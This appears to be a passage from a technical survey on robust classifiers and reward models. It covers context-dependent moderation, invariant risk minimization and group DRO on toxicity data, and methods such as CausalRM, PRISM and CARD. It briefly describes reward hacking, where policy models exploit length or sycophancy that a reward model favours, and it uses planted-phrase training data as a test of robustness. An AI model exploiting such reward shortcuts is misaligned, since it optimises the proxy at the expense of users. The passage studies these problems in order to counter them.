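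Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained *FlexGuard* for a narrower purpose, to produce a continuous risk score for settings that differ in strictness. Moving the threshold on this score works like the offset $b_d$. It can make a workplace stricter than a game, but the same messages keep the same ranking in both settings.

### When the setting is unknown or misstated

A model that depends on the setting will make errors when it has the wrong one. In the joking-threat example, an informed model that believes game chat is a workplace errs 95% of the time, and with the opposite mistake it errs 80% of the time. If the setting is wrong in a random share $r$ of cases, the average error is

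$$.125(1-r) + .875r = .125 + .75r$$

At $r = .4$, this equals the blind model's 42.5%, so in this example a setting label is better than none if it is right more than 60% of the time.

Misstatements can also be deliberate. Someone who wants to threaten a colleague has a reason to present the exchange as a game. If every workplace message passes as game chat, the average error is again 42.5%, and the informed model no longer protects the people who receive the threats. The setting should therefore come from a source that the sender doesn't control, such as the platform's record of where the message appeared.

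Software agents may have no such record, because one agent can edit code, send an email and make a payment within a single task. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a model to choose the policy before it judges. The researchers grouped more than 20,000 records of agents' actions by the operation, the tool, the target and the limits on the interaction, and wrote a policy for each group. The model selects a policy by its title and scope description, then applies its detailed requirements. If the model selects the wrong policy, it will apply the wrong rules even if it reasons carefully.

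A correct policy can also leave a case undecided. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can lead SingGuard to give inconsistent verdicts. The rule "No threats" doesn't settle whether a joke counts as a threat, so a model has to decide using what it learned elsewhere, possibly from a community with different norms.

### Which differences to keep

The case for conditioning judgements on the setting is that many differences in norms are legitimate. Gamers who enjoy trading mock threats aren't harming the office workers who don't, and a medical site needs images that a children's site should block. A single standard would impose one group's norms on everyone else, usually the norms of the group that supplied the most training data.

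The main objection to conditioning a model on a community is that the model also learns the community's prejudices. Suppose 90% of raters on one forum accept jokes that demean an ethnic minority, while only 15% of raters elsewhere do. Statistically this looks just like the mock threats, so a model trained to respect local norms will approve the jokes on that forum. People whom the jokes target may also have left the forum, so high acceptance among the remaining raters doesn't show that the jokes did no harm.

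On its own, pooling the data protects the minority only when the prejudiced community supplies a small share of it. If the forum supplies only a tenth of the verdicts, most of the pooled verdicts reject the jokes, and a model that ignores the domain rejects them everywhere. If the forum supplies 80%, the pooled acceptance rate is 75%, and such a model approves the jokes even in communities that reject them.

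Neither method identifies which differences deserve to be kept, because verdicts show what people accept, not whether they have good reasons, so someone has to decide. One way to apply that decision is to write a set of rules that hold everywhere and let communities add prohibitions but not exceptions. A message is then acceptable only if it passes both the shared rules and the community's own. The shared rules might forbid demeaning people for their ethnicity but not cover mock threats, which a workplace could ban and a game could allow.

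The people who write the shared rules may also mistake their own customs for universal standards. Communities will disagree about how far the shared rules should extend, and a better classifier can't settle that. Written rules at least make it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. Anyone can read a rule that permits ethnic insults and object to it, but the same permission in the weights attached to a domain token may go unnoticed until someone tests for it. Written rules help only to the extent that the model follows them, and the evidence from SafePyramid suggests that what a classifier permits can differ considerably from its written policy.

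## Learning rules that hold across several training environments

A model that knows the setting can apply different norms in different places. When several settings share a norm, the differences between them help to show which features are reasons for the verdict. If comments containing insults tend to be labelled "toxic" on every forum, but comments mentioning Islam tend to be labelled "toxic" on only some, the mentions are probably not the reason for the label. Several training methods build on this idea. They need verdicts from at least two domains, which the literature calls environments, but no data from the target domain.

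### The same relation, not the same distribution

Domain-adversarial training tries to make $p(u)$, the distribution of representations, the same in every domain. The alternative is to make $p(y \mid u)$ the same, so that a representation implies the same verdict in every domain, even if it is more common in some domains than in others.

Suppose 10% of messages on one forum are hostile and 40% on another. On both, 95% of hostile messages and 1% of the others are violations, so violations make up about 10% of messages on the first forum and 39% on the second. A representation that records only whether a message is hostile therefore predicts the same probability of a violation on both forums. Domain-adversarial training would still penalise this representation, because it helps to tell the forums apart. Matching the distribution of representations within each class would also penalise it, since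 91% of violations are hostile on the first forum and 98% on the second.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the same argument with a class whose share rises from 50% to 90%. They say feature matching allows at most 20% accuracy, but this seems to be a mistake, since the base-rate argument gives 60% when the source error is zero.

The requirement does not tolerate every difference in violation rates. Under pure label shift, $p(y \mid u)$ changes, so a genuine but inconclusive clue looks unstable. In the earlier fraud example, the same message had a 90% probability of fraud in one domain and 32% in the other. The requirement suits cases where the rates differ because the messages differ, or where the features leave little doubt about the verdict.

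A method that looks for stable relations also assumes that the environments share a norm. If gamers accept joking threats and office workers don't, threats relate to verdicts differently in the two groups, and the method will tend to discard threats as a feature.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for an encoder $\phi$ on which a single task head $w$ is the best possible head in every environment at once. With $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

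$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e \mathcal{L}_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} \mathcal{L}_e(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve, because every change to the encoder changes the best head in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which $\phi$ outputs the score itself and the head is a single number fixed at 1:

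$$\min_{\phi} \sum_e \left[ \mathcal{L}_e(\phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_e(w \cdot \phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

A derivative of zero means slightly scaling all the scores up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. A positive derivative means the scores are too extreme for that environment, and a negative one means they aren't extreme enough.

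In a small example, half the comments on each of two forums are toxic, and 90% of the training data come from forum A. On both forums, insults appear in 75% of toxic comments and 25% of harmless ones. An identity term, such as "Muslim", appears in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones on forum A, but these figures are reversed on forum B. The model can use only one of the two features.

| Feature used | Error on A | Error on B | Error on pooled data |
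|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term | .10 | .90 | .18 |
| Insult | .25 | .25 | .25 |

Ordinary training on the pooled data produces a model that relies on the identity term. Suppose the model gives a comment the score $a$ if a feature is present and $-a$ if it is absent. If the feature agrees with the verdict for a share $p_e$ of comments on forum $e$, the derivative in the penalty is $a(\sigma(a) - p_e)$. For insults, $a = 1.10$ makes $\sigma(a) = .75$, so the derivative is zero on both forums. For the identity term, the best value on the pooled data is $a = 1.52$, which gives derivatives of −0.12 on A and +1.09 on B. Only $a = 0$ makes both derivatives zero, because any other value would require $\sigma(a)$ to be .90 and .10 at once.

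If the identity term's link to the verdict flips between the two training forums, giving the forums equal weight is enough to make the insult the better choice. The problem is harder when the term is only weaker on forum B, where it agrees with the verdict for 80% of comments, and flips only after deployment. With equal weights, the derivatives at the identity term's best fit are −0.09 and +0.09, so the penalty is 0.015 before multiplying by $\lambda$. Using the term instead of the insult lowers the total loss from 1.12 to 0.85, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 18 before the insult gives the lower objective.

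### Worst-case and equal losses

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO's results depend on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups are the two forums in the harder version of the example, relying on the identity term gives a worst-group error of .20 and relying on the insult gives .25, so group DRO keeps the identity term. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a group for each combination of a suspected feature and a verdict. One group would then be harmless comments that contain the identity term. A model that relies on the term gets all of these comments wrong, so group DRO rejects it.

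Large networks need an extra precaution, such as stopping training early, because they can fit every training example. The worst group's training loss is then near zero, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this on a task where BERT judges whether two sentences contradict each other, and where words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. When training continued until the model fitted nearly every training example, group DRO got 66.4% of the worst group's test examples right and ordinary training got 65.7%. When training stopped early, group DRO got 77.7% right and ordinary training got 66.0%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 81.4%, about a point lower than ordinary training's.

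Risk extrapolation (REx) starts from the differences between environments and asks what would happen if they grew. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, give two versions. The minimax version is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}} \; \sum_e \lambda_e \mathcal{L}_e(\theta)$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ this is group DRO over environments. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ extends the trend beyond the training data. Take $\lambda_{\min} = -1$ and use error rates in place of losses. The identity term's errors of .10 and .20 then give $2 \times .20 - .10 = .30$, which is worse than the insult's .25. The simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses:

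$$\min_\theta \; \sum_e \mathcal{L}_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_m)$$

| Method | What it penalises | Labels it needs, besides verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Scores whose best scale differs between environments | The environment of each training example |
| V-REx | Unequal losses between environments | The environment of each training example |
| Group DRO | The loss of the worst group | The group of each training example |

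None of the methods needs these extra labels after training. But equal losses are a questionable aim when verdicts are noisier in some environments than in others. If annotators agree on nearly every case from one forum but disagree on a quarter of those from another, V-REx can equalise the losses by making the model worse on the first. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx does poorly on artificial data of this kind, while IRM still works.

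The standard demonstration uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The model has to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
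| Group DRO over environments | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and V-REx come close to 75%, the best possible accuracy without colour. But the researchers chose the training settings using the test environment, which a developer can't do before deployment.

### The toxicity case study

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Madras and colleagues repeated this design with about 450,000 real comments on news articles from the Civil Comments dataset. Annotators had marked whether each comment was toxic and which demographic groups, if any, it was about. About 28% of the comments about black people were toxic, compared with 11% overall, so a classifier may learn to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity.

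The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of four topics: black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, and people with mental illnesses or learning disabilities (which they call "NeuroDiverse"). For each topic, they selected comments to make three environments of equal size. Half the comments in each environment were toxic, and half were about the group. What varied was the overlap:

| Environment | Toxic comments about the group | Harmless comments about the group |
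|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Test | 10% | 90% |

The study therefore tests one kind of shift, a reversed correlation between topic and toxicity. The share of toxic comments stays the same, so the study doesn't test how well IRM tolerates different violation rates. All the comments come from the same dataset, and the correct verdict on each comment stays the same. The shift is a covariate shift in the texts, although it has the same effect as concept shift on a model that uses only the topic.

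A pretrained language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each comment into a vector, and a logistic regression classified it. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs:

| Topic | Ordinary, training environments | IRM, training environments | Ordinary, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
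| NeuroDiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM gained between 5 and 10 points on three topics and nothing on the fourth. Guessing would score 50%, so even the better results are weak. To estimate what a model that ignored the topic could achieve, Adragna and colleagues trained a classifier on comments that mention no demographic group, and it reached 80.3%. They chose the settings for both methods partly by test accuracy, picking the best of 50 random combinations, so either method might do worse in practice.

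They measured fairness in two ways. The equalized odds distance is the average of the gaps in false-positive rate and false-negative rate between comments about the group and other comments. The demographic parity distance is the gap in the share of comments flagged. For both, zero counts as perfectly fair.

| Topic | Equalized odds, ordinary | Equalized odds, IRM | Demographic parity, ordinary | Demographic parity, IRM |
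|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 49.6% | 29.8% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| Muslims | 48.8% | 32.5% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 38.2% | 23.6% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| NeuroDiverse people | 26.9% | 25.0% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The equalized odds results are good evidence that IRM relied less on the topic. The demographic parity results say very little, because 10% of the test comments about the group are toxic and 90% of the others are. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares and have a distance of 80%. (The published parity figures also seem to be half of what the definition gives, judging by the accuracies and the equalized odds distances.)

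The researchers also added a feature to each vector to mark whether the comment is about the group. Test accuracy then fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training, but with IRM it fell by about 2 points on three topics and 6 on the fourth. This supports the explanation that IRM does better because it relies less on the topic.

It is less clear what IRM relied on instead. Adragna and colleagues suspected that it used the length of the comment. They replaced the Sentence-BERT vectors with either the sum or the average of the comment's word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum is usually larger for longer comments.

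| Comment vector | Ordinary, training environments | IRM, training environments | Ordinary, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Without information about length, IRM did no better than chance. Length predicts toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so it passes the test for invariance. But length doesn't make a comment toxic, and it would predict toxicity poorly on a platform that limits the length of posts. The collapse may have another explanation. Averaged word vectors probably still contain some information about insults, but they are much smaller than the summed ones, and the regression penalised large weights, which may have made that information harder to use.

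### CivilComments in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made the same comments a standard test of worst-group accuracy by including them in its collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. This version has 447,998 comments, with 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. It keeps the natural mix of comments instead of reversing a correlation. Pairing each of eight identity groups (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white) with each of two verdicts gives 16 overlapping slices, and a model's score is its accuracy on the slice where it does worst.

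Average accuracy on this benchmark can hide serious errors, because most comments are harmless. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), one classifier did worst on harmless comments that mention black people, judging only 44.0% of them correctly and calling the rest toxic. It was right on 60.1% of harmless comments that mention Muslims. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does with methods including ordinary training and group DRO.

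### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that IRM can keep spurious features even when training works perfectly and data are unlimited. They study linear encoders and features with normally distributed noise. If there are more training environments than spurious features, IRM finds the right rule, apart from some degenerate cases. If the number of environments is equal to or smaller than the number of spurious features, some combination of those features generally has the same relation to the verdict in every training environment.

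For instance, let two spurious features be identity terms and exclamation marks, with equal noise. The table gives each feature's average in toxic comments, measured from the midpoint between toxic and harmless ones, so harmless comments average the opposite value:

| Forum | Identity terms | Exclamation marks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C (new) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

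Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum predicts toxicity equally well on both training forums. A model that uses both the sum and the insults satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than one that uses only the insults, so the objective favours it. On forum C, the sum's correlation with toxicity reverses. A third training forum would usually expose the problem, but ordinary text may have hundreds of spurious features.

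Nonlinear encoders cause a different problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features in the region containing nearly all the training examples and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, so it scores almost the same in training as the right model. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it can be wrong about almost every case. Similar results hold for V-REx and related methods.

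IRMv1 only approximates IRM, which introduces further errors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows it failing on variants of the coloured digits. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that two environments are often enough in practice. Two were enough for the coloured digits, which have one spurious feature, and the environments differed in exactly that feature. The toxicity study varied only the topic, which may be why the model could still rely on length. A developer who knows which feature is spurious can build environments that expose it, but could also use that knowledge directly to define groups for group DRO.

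*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN, which infers the environments from side information when nobody has labelled them. For posts, this information might be the date or the forum. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because all the parts then have the same correlations.

### Ordinary training as a rival

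*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that trains every method under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on IRM, but they found that no method they tested beat carefully tuned ordinary training by a significant margin. They don't claim that no method ever could.

Krueger and colleagues' own results on DomainBed agree. On three sets of photographs and drawings, V-REx and IRM each came within about 1.3 points of ordinary training, sometimes above and sometimes below. Even on DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, all three scored about 52%. Here the settings were chosen using validation data that resemble the training environments. A model that uses colour scores better on such data, so this method is likely to favour a penalty too weak to remove the model's reliance on colour. It would be better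 to choose $\lambda$ or $\beta$ using a modest set of verdicts from an environment where the suspected correlation is different.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a reason to expect small gains from invariance. If annotators read the text and apply the same norm everywhere, $p(y \mid x)$ is already stable, and a large model with enough varied data can learn it by ordinary training. They expect invariance to help more when data are scarce, but less when the model is too simple to express the right rule. Adragna and colleagues, by contrast, chose logistic regression because they expected simple models to learn more spurious correlations and therefore gain more from IRM. If Adragna and colleagues are right, the gains they found may shrink with a fine-tuned language model.

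### Language models trained on preferences

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data. It points out that the reward may be reliable in some contexts and only a rough proxy in others, a difficulty the digit experiments don't have. Equalising losses would then be a mistake for the same reason as with noisy verdicts, since it could pull the model's behaviour in the reliable contexts towards its behaviour in the unreliable ones.

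*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) adds an invariance penalty to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper applies this to recommending products or media, not to judging conduct. The penalty measures how much the distribution of the model's outputs differs between environments. This is closer to matching feature distributions than to IRM's condition, so it may share the weakness of feature matching when people's preferences really differ between environments.

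## Making reward models ignore named features

In the toxicity experiments, invariant risk minimization may have partly replaced a classifier's reliance on a comment's topic with reliance on its length. A developer who already suspects a feature can target it directly, without needing domains in which it correlates differently with the label. In reward models, length and agreement with the user are well-known examples. Answers with these features tend to win comparisons, so a language model trained on the reward produces more of them, whether or not its answers improve.

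Recent methods are fairly good at making a reward model ignore a stock phrase or a string of emojis. Making it ignore length is harder, since a longer answer may be better because it says more.

### Reasons and the features that accompany them

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw the problem as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. Features that are reasons for preferring an answer, such as a correct result, should have an arrow to the reward. Features that merely accompany those reasons, such as length, should not, but ordinary training adds an arrow from them anyway if they help predict which answer is preferred.

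A reward is counterfactually invariant to a feature if it would stay the same when someone changed that feature and left alone everything the feature doesn't affect. Write $y(s)$ for the answer as it would have been with the feature at value $s$. The requirement is

$$r(x, y(s)) = r(x, y(s')) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

This compares two versions of one answer. Statistical independence is a different requirement that compares groups of answers, so the rewards of long answers must have the same distribution as those of short ones.

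Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its useful points $C$ and its padding $P$, both measured from their averages. The two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and people always prefer the answer with more useful points.

| Reward | Correlation with length | Effect of adding padding | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ (useful points) | .71 | None | 100% |
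| $C + P$ (length) | 1 | Raises it | 75% |
| $C - P$ | 0 | Lowers it | 75% |

The figure is 75% because two answers differ as much in padding as in content. The padding difference is larger in half of all pairs, and in half of those it favours the worse answer.

The reward in the last row is independent of length, yet it picks the better answer no more often than counting words does. The right reward does not change when an answer is padded, but it still correlates strongly with length, so a method that removes all correlation with length would rule it out.

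### The factored causal reward model

Yang and colleagues' CausalRM splits the representation into a part the reward may use and a part it may not. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector $h$. An encoder then computes two smaller vectors from $h$, a causal part $z^c$ with 128 features and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. For each feature, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and training samples the feature's value from that distribution. A linear reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone.

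The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} + \lambda^c\mathcal{L}^c_{KL} + \lambda_{rec}\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda^{nc}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{KL} - \lambda_{adv}\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

| Loss | When it is low | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{pref}$ | The reward head scores the winner above the loser | 1 |
| $\mathcal{L}^c_{KL}$ | $z^c$ carries little information about the answer | 0.001 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ | A linear layer can rebuild $h$ from $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ together | 0.001 |
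| $\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{KL}$ | $z^{nc}$ carries little information about the answer | 0.001 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ | An adversary can pick the winner from $z^{nc}$ alone | 0.05, subtracted |

$\mathcal{L}_{pref}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ are both Bradley-Terry losses. The two KL losses penalise the encoder for passing on information. A feature with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ adds a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \ln v)$, which is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $v = 1$ for every answer, making the feature pure noise. A mean of 2 with a variance of 0.1 adds 2.7. An informative feature therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the other losses by more than its penalty. The reconstruction loss stops the encoder from discarding everything.

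CausalRM uses gradient reversal differently from domain-adversarial training. In domain-adversarial training, the adversary tries to predict the domain from the features used for the verdict. CausalRM's adversary tries to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$, the features that the reward head can't use. Reversing the gradient stops reasons for the preference from leaking into those features.

Leakage of spurious features into $z^c$ matters more for distribution shift than leakage in the other direction, and the objective does little to prevent it. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the training comparisons. If $z^{nc}$ records length, the adversary can lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.61, so the objective rewards the encoder for removing length from $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction loss still rewards recording length somewhere, and recording it in $z^c$ also lowers the preference loss. Only the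 small penalty on $z^c$ discourages this.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, $z^c$ contains exactly the true reasons, up to an invertible transformation. Among other things, there must be several environments in which the spurious features vary, and $z^c$ must have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training has no environments and no term that enforces a constant distribution of $z^c$ across them.

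The experimental results are better than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions and on human comparisons of helpful and harmless chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. InfoRM, an earlier method, has a single compressed representation and no adversary.

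| Test | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, same source | 67.9 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Maths, five other benchmarks | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, four other benchmarks | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue with a planted phrase, same source | 59.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue with a planted phrase, other benchmarks | 53.9 | 57.3 | 61.2 |

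In the first four rows, CausalRM's gain over the ordinary model is only slightly larger on new benchmarks than on the source (2.6 points against 2.2 for maths and 1.7 for dialogue). Most of the gain therefore looks like a general improvement rather than protection against distribution shift.

The last two rows show results for a known spurious feature. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then to 30% of both in the test data. If they made each addition independently, exactly one answer has the phrase in 42% of test pairs, and it is the better answer half the time. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase in those pairs, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would score 62%. The ordinary model scored 59.2%, so it probably relied on the phrase almost completely. CausalRM scored only 1.7 points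 lower than when it was trained on clean data.

Compression alone accounts for two thirds of CausalRM's advantage on the source data (7.6 of 11.4 points). The adversary also helped, since removing it lowered performance by 3.3 points, although the objective seems to push such a predictive phrase towards the reward head. The paper's experiments don't show why so little of it reached that head.

CausalRM's parts also depend on one another. On the five other maths benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 83.0%, while CausalRM scored 81.5% without the adversary and 74.6% without either penalty on information. Of the six reduced versions tested, only the one without reconstruction matched the ordinary model, at 83.1%.

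The gains carried over to training. A language model trained with CausalRM's reward solved 89.6% of the problems on those five benchmarks, compared with 83.1% for one trained with the ordinary reward model and 88.5% for one trained with GoalRM, the best competing method.

### What the alternatives must be told

CausalRM needs only the usual comparisons. PRISM (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, 2025) and CARD (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, 2025) also need a measurement of the suspected feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) and the correction for unstable preferences in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) need edited answers instead.

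| Method | What the developer supplies | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | Comparisons only | Recovery of the reasons, given suitable environments |
| PRISM | A measurement of each suspected feature | A limit on expected loss, but not on reliance on the features |
| CARD | A measurement of the feature, or separate judgements from several annotators | Recovery of what is independent of the feature, or of what all the annotators use |
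| Selective tie learning | A way to change the feature but keep the content | The best choice of ties, in a simple model and for small changes |
| Correction for unstable preferences | Examples of edits that flip the preference | Nothing formal |

### Methods that measure the feature

PRISM treats each shortcut as a group of transformations, such as lengthening an answer or changing its tone, to which the reward should be invariant. In practice, it measures features and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

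$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and $\Phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$. The similarity $K$ is 1 if the two answers have identical measurements and near 0 if they differ greatly. The first term encourages a larger margin when the answers are similar, because a shortcut can't explain the preference in that case. The effect is small, since even with $\lambda_1$ at its maximum of 0.1, a similar pair with equal scores gets only 5% more weight in training. The second term, which penalises any correlation between the reward and a feature across a batch of answers, probably matters more.

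The correlation penalty leads to the mistake in the padding example, because it penalizes the right reward $C$ for its .71 correlation with length but does not penalize $C - P$. The measured features also include creativity and helpfulness, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10. Penalizing correlation with helpfulness works directly against the purpose of a reward model, unless the penalty is too weak to matter.

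On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences in content and style, it scored 71.0% and its nearest competitor 70.1%. Its correlations with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench were close to zero. But at the hardest level of RM-Bench, PRISM chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, and five comparison models did better, the best scoring 53.0%. Choosing at random between two responses would score about 50%, so PRISM's lower score suggests that some other cue still misleads it.

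CARD is designed to separate the underlying factors before it learns preferences. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into random features and reconstructs the text from them. CARD divides these features into a spurious part and a part that must be independent of the measured feature $S$. Its loss is the sum of three terms: the error in reconstructing the text, a KL term that keeps the features close to a learned distribution given $S$, and a penalty for any dependence between the second part and $S$. A small network then learns the reward from the second part alone.

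Ng and colleagues call the result counterfactually invariant, but they define the factors to keep as the largest set independent of $S$. If $S$ is length, an answer's useful points aren't independent of it, so CARD would classify them as spurious. The definition suits a feature that someone sets separately from the content, such as an opening phrase.

The guarantee requires every event that depends on the spurious factors to have a different probability for at least two values of $S$. Two values can't be enough when a factor is continuous, although Ng and colleagues say they can be. Suppose $S$ sorts answers into "short" and "long", and the length factor is normal with variance 1, centred on 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones. The factor lies between −1 and 2 for 82% of the answers in each group, so this event depends only on length but has the same probability for both values of $S$.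 Any larger finite number of groups has the same problem with other, less simple events. CausalRM's theorem places the same condition on its environments. The method may still work without the guarantee. In a synthetic test with a two-valued $S$, CARD's features and the true ones predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of .83, where 1 is perfect.

CARD also has a version for cases where the spurious features are unknown. It looks for the factors that all annotators use, assuming that every annotator responds to all the genuine reasons and that no spurious feature influences everyone. If all annotators liked long answers, the second assumption would fail and CARD would treat length as a genuine reason.

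Ng and colleagues tested the measured version on two planted features. The first was the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which usually accompanied correct answers in the training data. The second was the topic of shoe reviews, with positive training reviews about colour and negative ones about size. The table gives the lowest accuracy as the researchers varied these links in the test data. CRM is an earlier method that adds an invariance penalty.

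| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .47 | .31 |
| CRM | .54 | .34 |
| CARD | .63 | .60 |
| Random scores | .49 | .49 |

Much of the improvement on shoe reviews comes from the autoencoder rather than from removing the spurious part. A reward model that used both parts already reached an accuracy of .55, compared with .31 for the ordinary model. Removing the spurious part added another .05 and had a clearer effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from .42 to .15. An accuracy of .60 is low for telling good reviews from bad ones, so the compressed features have probably lost some information about sentiment.

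### Methods that edit the answers

A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Each answer is equally likely to receive the label "preferred", so the feature can't help to predict the label. If the model scores them $m$ points apart, the average loss is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest, at .69, when $m = 0$ and rises to 1.13 when the scores are two points apart. Moya and colleagues apply this in direct preference optimization, where an answer's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did.

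Ties avoid the trade-off in the padding example. A tie between an answer and its padded copy teaches the reward model that padding adds no value. The remaining comparisons between thin and thorough answers still teach it to value useful points, so the reward can become invariant to padding without becoming independent of length.

Many ties have almost no effect on training because the model already scores both answers equally. Selective tie learning trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, uses that model to choose the most useful ties from a pool, and then trains a new model on the comparisons and the chosen ties. Moya and colleagues analyse models whose scores are weighted sums of genuine and spurious features. They measure reliance on the spurious features as their average squared contribution to the difference between two answers' scores.

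Their more exact selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce this reliance. The estimate combines the size of $m$, which determines how strongly the tie pushes, with the direction of the push after the other weights have readjusted. Some ties increase the reliance. Choosing the ties with the largest predicted reductions is optimal as long as their total weight in training is small.

A rule that needs less compute selects the ties with the largest absolute margin $|m|$, which requires only scoring the answers. If the differences between tied answers follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m \tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

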